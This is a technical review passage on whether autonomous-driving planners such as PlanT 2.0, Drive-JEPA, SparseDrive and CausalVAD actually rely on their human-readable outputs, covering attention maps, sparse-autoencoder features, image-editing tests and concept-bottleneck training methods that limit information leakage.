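The planner PlanT 2.0 reads only labels. It receives a list of boxes, each with a position, heading and class, along with a road map, the speed limit and the route. It has no camera images, so deleting a box removes the object completely from its input. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) deleted each object in turn from more than 80,000 scenes in the CARLA simulator, where the boxes are always correct.

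They define the relevance of object o as

R_o = max(Δv_o / 2.0, D_o / 1.5)

where Δv_o is the change in planned speed in metres per second and D_o is the average shift of the planned path in metres. An object is relevant if R_o is greater than 1. The two constants come from a useful control. PlanT 2.0 is sensitive to the order of its list, so the researchers reshuffled the same objects and measured how much the plan changed. In 99% of cases, the change was no more than 2.0 metres per second or 1.5 metres. Anything larger is therefore unlikely to be an effect of the order alone.

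These limits are high for a car in a city. An object that slows the car by 1.9 metres per second (nearly 7 kilometres per hour) counts as irrelevant if it does not also shift the path. The study therefore identifies large effects reliably but provides little information about small ones.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested whether attention weights, which engineers often display to explain a network, identify the same objects. They ranked the objects in each scene by attention and counted those above the first large drop between neighbours in the ranking as important. The table gives the results for the method that adds up attention across all layers. The first two columns use a drop by a factor of at least 1.1, which found the largest number of relevant objects. The last column uses a drop by a factor of at least 2, which gave the fewest false alarms.

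| Scene | Found, one relevant object | Found, two relevant objects | Correct when attention selects one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Attention usually selected the vehicle directly ahead. On a single-lane road, that vehicle is nearly always the relevant object if there is one, but often it is moving fast enough that nothing is relevant. In one junction scene, attention selected a vehicle leaving the junction ahead of the car instead of one crossing the car's path.

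The low figures for two relevant objects may be partly due to the ranking rule. Suppose two relevant vehicles have attention scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and the next object has 0.10. The first score is 1.2 times the second, so a threshold of 1.1 ends the selection after one vehicle. The poor precision on straight roads is harder to attribute to the rule, and it is a good reason not to treat a map of attention weights as an explanation of a plan.

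Removing one object at a time can also miss relevant objects. If a pedestrian and a red light each require the car to stop, removing either one leaves the plan unchanged, so neither seems to matter. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids this by starting with an empty scene and adding one object at a time, so both would count as relevant. But that method can miss objects that matter only together. An oncoming car may have no effect on the plan when the road is otherwise empty, but still prevent the self-driving car from passing a parked van.

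PlanT 2.0 would also allow a more precise test than removal, because a researcher could move a box directly in small steps. This would show how the planner uses the labelled position, but only for planners that take boxes as input.

### Changing features that nobody labelled

The network in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* has no boxes or map, only an extra output for depth. It gathers what it needs into a single vector of 384 numbers, proposes 50 paths from it, and chooses one. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as at most 24 active features from a list of 384. The researchers then raised one feature at a time:

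z′ = max(0, z + α · s)

Here z is the feature's value, s is a scale based on its usual variation, and α goes up to 2. They converted the result back into a vector and reran the last part of the planner. In the 64 scenes where one feature was naturally most active, changing it consistently increased braking, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations at α = 2.

The researchers also edited images to test whether such features respond to what the camera shows. A vision-language model proposed a suitable change for 615 of 1,000 scenes, such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and an image editor made each change. For the features that responded most to edits that should make the car stop, the researchers compared how the edit changed the feature with how raising the feature changed the braking.

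A feature's response to the image and its effect on braking had the same sign in 61% of cases, with a correlation of 0.172. The response therefore accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect (0.172 squared).

In a separate comparison on ordinary, unedited scenes, the researchers measured how each feature correlated with the plan, then checked whether raising the feature had the effect the correlation suggested. Agreement was fairly good for sideways movement (a correlation of 0.69), weaker for braking (0.43) and negative for path curvature (−0.29). Features that were more active on curved paths tended, if anything, to straighten the path when raised. The researchers attribute this partly to curvature being numerically sensitive. Still, it is a measured example of how a quantity that can be read accurately from a network may not control the output it correlates with.

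They also tested how much these features depend on the camera by rerunning 9,000 images with three route commands and two driving histories, one stationary and one moving steadily. The command and history alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image alone accounted for 14%, and its interaction with the other inputs accounted for another 19%. These shares depend on the two histories chosen, since being stationary and moving are very different states, but the result fits the earlier evidence that ego status can dominate a plan.

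*Driving the Wrong Way* applies sparse autoencoders to two other planners. One of them, GTRS, gives each candidate path separate scores for criteria such as collisions, progress and obeying traffic lights. The researchers found a group of features that were active when a car was ahead, then set individual features to their average value and measured the change in each score. These features affected the traffic-light score as well as the collision scores. The researchers suggest that GTRS had learned to associate a close vehicle ahead with traffic lights because the two often occur together. A display could show both the car and the light correctly, and a passenger still could not tell that the network was using the car as evidence about the light.

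In both studies, people named the features afterwards by looking at the scenes that activated them. The results show that internal features can control a plan, but they do not show whether any displayed output does.

### A fact sheet beside a frozen planner

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) tested labelled information more directly in *Seeing Is Not Steering* by adding it from outside the planner. They kept the weights fixed in Drive-JEPA, a planner that proposes 32 paths and scores them. A fine-tuned vision-language model wrote a fact sheet for each scene, listing the traffic light, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the positions and speeds of road users, the width of free road, and the distance to the first required stop.

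The facts could affect driving in two ways. In one design, a learned network took them as input. In the other, a hand-written check removed every proposed path that contradicted a stated fact, such as a path that crossed the stop line at a stated red light or came within half a metre of a stated road user. Drive-JEPA's own scores then determined which of the remaining paths was used. This check resembles the re-ranking step in SparseDrive, except that the facts come from a separate model.

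Any change to a poor plan might improve its score, so Jain and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the facts themselves had helped. In one, the check received facts from a different scene. The other replaced the plan with the planner's next-best path in the same frames where the check had changed it. The table shows the gain in points on a difficult version of the NAVSIM benchmark, where Drive-JEPA alone scores 41.2 out of 100. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

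| Fact check compared with | Facts from the model | Exact facts |
|---|---|---|
| No fact check | +2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | +4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) |
| Facts from another scene | +3.5 (1.0 to 5.9) | +4.4 (2.4 to 6.5) |
| Next-best path, same frames | +2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) | +3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

The content of the facts clearly helped when they were exact, taken from the map and annotations. The advantage over the next-best path could be zero when the model used its own facts. The check changed the plan in 1,221 frames, and the stated reason held in the simulator in only 40% of them. Further training made several kinds of fact more accurate, but the gain from using the check fell from 2.4 points to 1.2.

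One of the two learned designs was a network that re-ranked the 32 paths. When the researchers removed the facts from its input, it changed its choice in more than a third of frames, so it passed a removal test. Yet its chosen path agreed with the fact sheet in only about half of the frames, and it scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them. The network used the facts, but often not according to their meaning. A planner could use a latent query the same way. Jain and colleagues caution that both of their learned designs were weak, scoring below Drive-JEPA alone, and that a better one might use the facts properly.

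In a later experiment, the researchers built a stronger system around Drive-JEPA and used the fact sheet only to limit how far the car could travel. On 344 ordinary NAVSIM scenes where Drive-JEPA alone failed badly, for instance by colliding, the limit raised the score by 3.7 points. But limits taken from other scenes did about as well, with a difference of 0.6 points and a confidence interval from −2.7 to 3.8. Stopping sooner seems to have helped whether or not the stated distance was right. On the remaining scenes, the limit lowered the score by 2.1 points.

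### Editing the camera image

Researchers can erase an object from the camera image instead of changing the network. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) did this with 210 nuScenes images and Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model that combines a language model with a network for generating paths. An image-editing model painted plausible background over one object at a time, producing 3,062 edited images. The researchers then measured the average distance between the paths Alpamayo 1 planned before and after each edit.

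Some of the average effects make sense. Removing a red light moved the planned path by 0.76 metres, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one, although the researchers could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres, and removing a car moved it by 0.35 metres.

The results for individual objects were much less reliable. Alpamayo 1 generates paths partly at random, so the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Only about 40% of the objects ranked among a scene's three most influential stayed in the top three. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. The test conditions were also unusual for the model, which received a single still image with its other cameras blanked out. A noise limit like the one for PlanT 2.0 would have helped separate real effects from random variation.

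Panda and colleagues also examined the vector that the language model passes to the path generator. In about 17% of cases, erasing an object barely changed this vector but still moved the path noticeably. They conclude that some information reaches the path by another route, which a tester examining only this vector would have missed.

Image edits have their own side effects. In one failed example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, the editor added a stop sign but also warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. Even a perfect edit changes everything downstream of the camera, including the BEV features, latent queries, boxes and plan. Erasing a pedestrian from PARA-Drive's images would remove the pedestrian's box and might stop the car from braking, even though the planner receives neither the box nor the query behind it. An image edit can therefore show that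 the pedestrian's presence in the images caused the braking, but not that the detection did.

This also limits what image edits can show about written explanations. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* erases the object named in a model's reasoning as the cause of its action, then reruns the model to get new reasoning and a new path. If both change, the object affected both, but the path may not have depended on the reasoning.

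Combining an image edit with a query swap would be more informative. A tester could erase the pedestrian from the image, then put the pedestrian's original query back before the planner runs. If the car brakes again, the query was enough to cause the braking. If it does not, the planner's information about the pedestrian probably came from somewhere else, such as the BEV features.

### The missing experiment

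None of these studies edits a latent query until the query's own decoder head outputs a chosen value, then reruns the planner. Two literature searches in late 2026 found no other study that does this. Jeon and colleagues came closest, but they edited vectors using separately trained probes instead of the network's own decoder head. The traffic-light edit in DriveInsight changed a labelled input, not a query.

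The experiment would need little new tooling, since Guo and colleagues already rerun SparseDrive's planning head for each altered query. A tester could replace the zeros with an edited vector, then run the planner after changing only the vector, only the anchor box, and both. Comparing the three plans would show whether the planner follows the vector or the anchor box.

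## Training a planner to depend on its labelled outputs

The boxes on the screen may have little effect on a planner's decisions, so engineers can try to train a planner that relies on them. Researchers first developed several of the methods for image classification, and some reduce accuracy considerably.

### Passing only yes-or-no concepts

Rounding concept scores before the label predictor receives them removes the fine detail in which most leaked information travels, but early models of this kind were less accurate than models with soft scores. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to recover the lost accuracy. They train the concept encoder and the label predictor separately, both on true concepts. To classify an image, the model draws lists of yes-or-no concepts at random according to the encoder's probabilities, runs the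 label predictor on each list and averages the answers:

p(y | x) = average of p(y | c) over lists c drawn from p(c | x)

Averaging the label predictor's output over 200 random draws of the binary concepts preserves the encoder's uncertainty, which rounding the scores destroys. In the brake-light example, a label predictor trained on the true concept learns that cars brake in half of the scenes with a vehicle ahead. A vehicle score of 0.95 therefore gives a braking probability of 0.475, and a score of 0.85 gives 0.425. These probabilities still differ slightly, but the label predictor saw only the true concept in training, so it could not learn that the difference between the scores signals brake lights.

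Lockhart and colleagues preserve uncertainty differently, by running the encoder several times with random neurons switched off, rounding each result and averaging the rounded values. On the digit task where accuracy should be 50%, this gave 50.2%. Averaging the scores without rounding them gave 64.9%, which suggests that unrounded scores still leak information after averaging.

Havasi and colleagues traced part of the lost accuracy to encoders that predict each concept separately. Suppose an encoder gives "light is red" and "light is green" a probability of 0.5 each. If the two are sampled independently, the light is both red and green a quarter of the time, and neither red nor green another quarter of the time. Their autoregressive encoder predicts concepts in sequence, each based on the values already sampled, so sampling "red" can rule out "green". The table shows the results on the bird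 task, where the concept list was complete. A concept prediction counts as correct only if all 112 concepts are right.

| Model | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, trained independently | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, trained jointly (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, trained jointly (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

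The autoregressive model came within a point of the best soft model. Correcting its concepts improved its answers, whereas correcting concepts made the jointly trained soft models worse. The comparison somewhat favours the hard models, because their label predictors had two layers and the soft models' were linear. The encoders in the first and fourth rows had the same training objective, so leakage can't explain the 20-point gap between them. A more likely cause is that the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60.

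The autoregressive encoder is slower to train. On a second task, predicting a warning score from hospital records, each pass took 173 seconds instead of 27.

### A side channel with a limited capacity

To handle incomplete concept lists, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no values, 20 for the hospital task and 100 for the birds. A small network predicts these values from the labelled concepts alone, so a user can also get a prediction that does not use the side channel. The models were about as accurate as leaky joint models when they used the side channel, and matched hard models built without one when they did not.

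The two predictions also give an estimate of how complete the concept list is:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

In the brake-light example, the concept "vehicle ahead" carries 0.311 of the 0.811 bits available about braking, so C is 0.38.

A hundred yes-or-no values can carry at most 100 bits, but this limit is loose, since naming one of 200 species takes fewer than eight bits. Corrections to the concepts still worked well with the side channel in place. However, Debot and Marra showed that a model can respond well to corrections while depending heavily on its side channel.

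### Training the planner apart from perception

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains models on shuffled concept labels to test whether their predictions depend on what the concepts mean. If they do, the models should do no better than guessing. Hard models stayed at or near that level on two sets of photographs, but a label-free model, which does not need human concept labels, was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with correct ones. Giving this model the true concepts sharply lowered its accuracy.

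Hard concepts can still be poor explanations. In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues predicted digits from meaningless yes-or-no concepts. Sun and colleagues replace the learned label predictor with a fixed table of which concepts belong to which class, but they also use the class of each training image to decide which concepts to mark as present. In driving, this would be like labelling pedestrians only in scenes where the driver braked, which would train the encoder to report a pedestrian in any scene where braking was likely.

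Rounding works better for a yes-or-no concept like "pedestrian ahead" than for a box, because a position along a 100-metre stretch of road can still take 200 values when rounded to the nearest half-metre. A network trained jointly on perception and planning could shift a vehicle's box by half a metre to signal that the vehicle's brake lights are on. Training the two parts separately removes this incentive, because the perception network is rewarded only for accurate boxes and the planner learns from ground-truth boxes.

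*Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes such a planner, trained on tracked road users, traffic lights and a detailed map, without camera images. The hand-written planners that Look attached to UniAD go further because they have no learned weights that could adapt to hidden signals in the boxes.

Training a planner on perfect bounding boxes has two drawbacks. The first is that the planner is unprepared for imperfect boxes. Engineers could add random position errors and missed detections during training. These errors contain no information about the scene, so the planner would learn to be cautious without learning a hidden code. The second drawback is that the planner would never see anything the boxes leave out, such as a police officer's raised hand.

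### Penalising surplus information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to remove surplus information from the representation itself. Ordinary training rewards a representation z_j for containing enough information to predict its concept c_j, but does not penalise any other information it contains. z_j could encode the whole image without raising the concept loss.

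Their remedy is a third term in the loss:

L = L_Y + β · Σ_j L_C,j + γ · Σ_j ‖z_j − g(c_j)‖²

Here g(c_j) is a code computed from the true concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the code is 3 for yes and −3 for no, and for a continuous concept it is three times the value. The penalty discourages any difference between the representations of images that share a concept value, and a positive γ sets its strength.

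During training, the network also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each z_j. If z_j is a single number and f_j(x) is its value before the noise, the penalty limits the surplus information:

I(z_j; x | c_j) ≤ ½ · average of (f_j(x) − g(c_j))²

The right side is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Suppose a network represents "no vehicle" as −3, a vehicle with its lights off as 2.5 and a vehicle with its lights on as 3.5. Half of the scenes contain a vehicle, and in those the squared difference from 3 is 0.25. The limit is therefore ½ · ½ · 0.25 = 0.0625 nats, or 0.09 bits, compared with the 0.5 bits that leaked in the original example. But the limit depends on the noise, and if an engineer switched the noise off while the car was driving, a planner could distinguish 2.5 from 3.5 every time.

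Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant properties of the images unlabelled, then measured how much more of the uncertainty about those properties the representation removed than the true concepts did. The table compares a standard concept bottleneck model with models trained at three penalty strengths. In the synthetic images, the task was to name an object's shape, and the unlabelled property was its horizontal position. The photographs came from ten classes, and 79 of their 143 automatically generated attributes were unlabelled.

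| Penalty | Surplus, synthetic images | Accuracy | Surplus, photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Low | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| High | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

On the synthetic images, a strong penalty removed the surplus and most of the accuracy, as expected when the concepts carry little information about the answer. On the photographs, it removed very little of either. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot, and street scenes vary more than small photographs of single objects.

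A low surplus score can also be misleading. On a second set of synthetic images, the low penalty reduced the surplus to 2.5%, but the model still classified every shape correctly. Hard models, whose label predictors received only the concepts, were correct about 30% of the time. The surplus score measured information about the colours of the floor and walls, so it could have missed a direct encoding of the shape. Similarly, an engineer who checked a driving network for information about brake lights and hand signals could miss a direct code for "brake".

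The penalty barely affected concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on the bird task at the highest setting. It also made corrections more reliable. With a low or medium penalty, the models gained more from partial corrections than the hard autoregressive model did, except on an animal dataset where all the models behaved alike.

The fixed code is the most attractive feature for driving. If a pedestrian's distance has its own number in the query, and training keeps that number close to three times the distance, a tester can change the represented distance by writing a new value instead of searching for a suitable vector. Almudévar and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They suggest adding a separate vector for useful unlabelled information, which would keep the concept representations clean but openly let information bypass them.

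### Randomly dropping inputs

One way to make a planner rely less on an input is to remove that input often during training. Cheng and colleagues did this with the ego status. Their planner turns speed, acceleration and steering into separate vectors and combines them through attention. During training, it drops each vector at random but always keeps the car's position and heading. The best version drops each vector 75% of the time. When the speed is missing, the planner can lower its loss only by making better use of the road and the other vehicles. All the inputs are available when the car drives.

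The scores below are out of 100 on nuPlan. In the closed-loop test, the other traffic follows the recording.

| What the planner receives about its own car | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 |
| Position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 |
| Also speed, acceleration and steering | 88.6 | 83.2 |
| The same, with dropout | 87.1 | 86.5 |

With the past motion, the planner imitated human paths best but drove by far the worst. Dropout raised the closed-loop score by 3.3 points and lowered the open-loop score by 1.5. A separate comparison of dropout rates in the same paper implies a closed-loop gain of about nine points. However, its starting score is identical to that of a version trained without added disturbances to the car's position, so the 3.3-point gain is probably the fairer figure.

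Ego status mainly harms planners that learn by imitation. In *DriveMLP* (2026), adding it lowered the closed-loop scores of two such planners, one of them from 61.3 to 54.8. Adding it to a planner trained by trial and error in closed loop raised the score from 78.8 to 90.4. During training, that planner's own plans determined what happened next, so continuing as before would not always have earned a reward.

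Dropout makes a planner rely less on the dropped input, but does not determine which inputs it relies on instead. In the planner from Cheng and colleagues, the remaining inputs are mostly labelled boxes and map elements. In DriveInsight, the BEV features were also available, and the planner could drive almost as well without its obstacle list. An engineer who wants a planner to depend on boxes should therefore drop the BEV features during training and keep the boxes, since dropping the boxes would teach the planner to do without them.

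Some researchers instead change where the ego status enters the network. *FlowDrive* (2025) supplies it to the planning head but not the scene encoder. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) modify VAD so that one branch builds BEV features without the ego status, another uses it, and a later module combines their plans. They also train the first branch to imitate the second's BEV features, because without information about the car's motion its view of moving objects is blurred. They acknowledge that this training could leak the ego status into the first branch. They argue from the design that the effect is negligible, but do not measure it.

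### CausalVAD

*CausalVAD* (CVPR 2026) tries to remove misleading context from the latent queries. In nuScenes, vehicles in straight lanes nearly always go straight, so a vehicle's query may represent "going straight" because of the lane, even while the vehicle is cutting in front of the car.

The researchers first built a dictionary of driving contexts. They ran a trained VAD over the whole training set and collected its queries for objects, map elements and the motion of road users. They then grouped similar queries and kept the average of each group, which gave ten object entries, three map entries and six motion entries. The dictionary stayed fixed while they trained a new network from scratch.

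For each query s, the new network uses attention to build a mixture m(s) of dictionary entries that resemble it, then subtracts part of the mixture:

s′ = s − G · m(s)

A small network learns to set the gate G, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the query. Before planning, the driving network corrects motion queries with the map entries and map queries with the motion entries. In the cutting-in example, this correction should subtract the part that resembles a straight lane and leave the vehicle's sideways movement. A similar step adjusts the scores used to classify each object.

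The correction adds only about six milliseconds to each plan. Compared with VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD on which it is based, CausalVAD reduced the average distance from the human path from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. Its closed-loop score on Bench2Drive was 49.8, up from 42.7.

These are good results, but they do not show that the subtracted part was misleading. The training loss is the same as VAD's, so the network learns to subtract whatever helps it imitate human drivers. The dictionary entries are averages of common queries and can contain useful information as well as misleading associations. The researchers derive the subtraction from a formula for causal effects, but they describe the subtraction as an approximation and assume that the useful and misleading parts of a query add together.

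The speed tests are less favourable than they appear. The table gives Bench2Drive driving scores with the speed input set to zero. The first pair comes from Tang and colleagues and the second from CausalVAD.

| Network | Correct speed | Speed set to zero | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 44.4 | 14.6 | 29.7 |
| Two-branch network | 49.5 | 19.9 | 29.6 |
| VAD-tiny | 42.7 | 12.1 | 30.6 |
| CausalVAD | 49.8 | 18.1 | 31.8 |

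Both new networks drive better than the originals at either setting, but they lose about as many points when the speed is wrong. Any planner should react to a false speed, so the losses do not prove that a shortcut remains. However, they give little support to the claim that the new networks rely on speed much less than the originals.

### What resistance to noise means

The researchers also added noise to the features that CausalVAD's planner uses to account for other road users. The table gives the collision rate at each noise level.

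| Noise | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.65% | 0.14% |
| 0.7 | 1.77% | 0.20% |
| 0.9 | 1.87% | 0.38% |

At the highest setting, the rate rose by 1.43 percentage points for VAD-tiny and by 0.27 for CausalVAD. The relative increases were much closer, with the rate reaching 4.3 times its starting value for VAD-tiny and 3.5 times for CausalVAD. The *CausalVAD* supplement takes the results as proof that the method has cut misleading links within the network.

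A planner that ignored other road users would pass this test perfectly. CausalVAD does not ignore them, since its collision rate rises with the noise, but it might use them less than VAD-tiny does. Its low collision rate without noise doesn't rule this out, because planners can avoid most recorded collisions on nuScenes with little information about traffic. The same noise would also disturb CausalVAD's queries less if they contain larger numbers than VAD-tiny's.

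A tester would need both of CADET's measures, stability and response, to tell whether a planner bases its decisions on better reasons or just relies less on road users. A planner that just relied less on them would react weakly to relevant and irrelevant road users alike. CADET's own repair, which masks suspicious queries while the car is driving, needs the same check.

### A proposal for training with corrected boxes

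The full-intervention loss and fine-tuning for intervenability both train a network on examples in which some concepts are set to their true values. The following is a proposal for a driving version, not a description of an existing system.

1. Match each latent query q_i to an annotated box b_i, as detection training already does.
2. Train a small encoder e that turns the numbers describing a box into a vector of the same length as a query.
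3. For each training scene, choose a random set M of matched road users and replace their queries with e(b_i).
4. Run the planner on both the original and the altered queries, and penalise the distance from the human path y in both cases.

L = L_plan(f(Q), y) + λ · L_plan(f(Q_M), y)

Q is the original set of queries and Q_M is the altered set. A replaced query contains only the road user's true box, so the planner has to learn to drive from the box. The engineer should also add encoded boxes for road users that the detector missed and delete queries for objects that do not exist. Scenes with these errors would teach the planner the most, because a correction that changes nothing does not train it to rely on the corrected value. If the planner also receives anchor boxes, they would have to change at the same time.

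The main weakness is that encoded boxes may differ noticeably from ordinary queries. The planner could then learn to rely on boxes when it receives an encoded one and on unlabelled information the rest of the time. It would respond well to every correction during testing, but on the road, where nobody makes corrections, its decisions would depend on the unlabelled information.

Adding the penalty from Almudévar and colleagues, ‖q_i − e(b_i)‖², would make the two kinds of vector more alike, but the queries would lose useful details such as brake lights. A compromise is to divide each query in two, apply the replacement and the penalty only to the part reserved for the box, and leave the rest as a known side channel. The planner could still bypass the boxes by using BEV features, so the engineer would have to remove those features or drop them often during training. The recorded human path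 is the right answer only for true boxes, so teaching the planner to react to a pedestrian who was never there would require a simulator and an expert that can plan a new path.

### Which methods give a guarantee

| Method | What holds by construction | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Planner receives only decoded outputs and ego status | All its information about the surroundings passes through outputs that people can read and edit | Whether the outputs hide other information, and whether the planner relies on ego status instead |
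| Perception and planner trained separately | Neither can learn a hidden code to suit the other | Whether the planner copes with real detection errors |
| Side channel of n yes-or-no values | At most n bits bypass the concepts | What those bits represent, and how much the plan depends on them |
| Penalty on surplus information | A limit on the surplus, if the noise stays on | Whether the limit is low enough, and whether it holds in unfamiliar scenes |
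| Input dropout, CausalVAD or training with corrected boxes | Nothing about what the planner relies on | Whether edits to the labelled outputs change the plan as they should |

The guarantees in the first two rows work best together, because a planner that reads only boxes could still learn a hidden code through joint training, and a separately trained planner could ignore the boxes if it also received BEV features.
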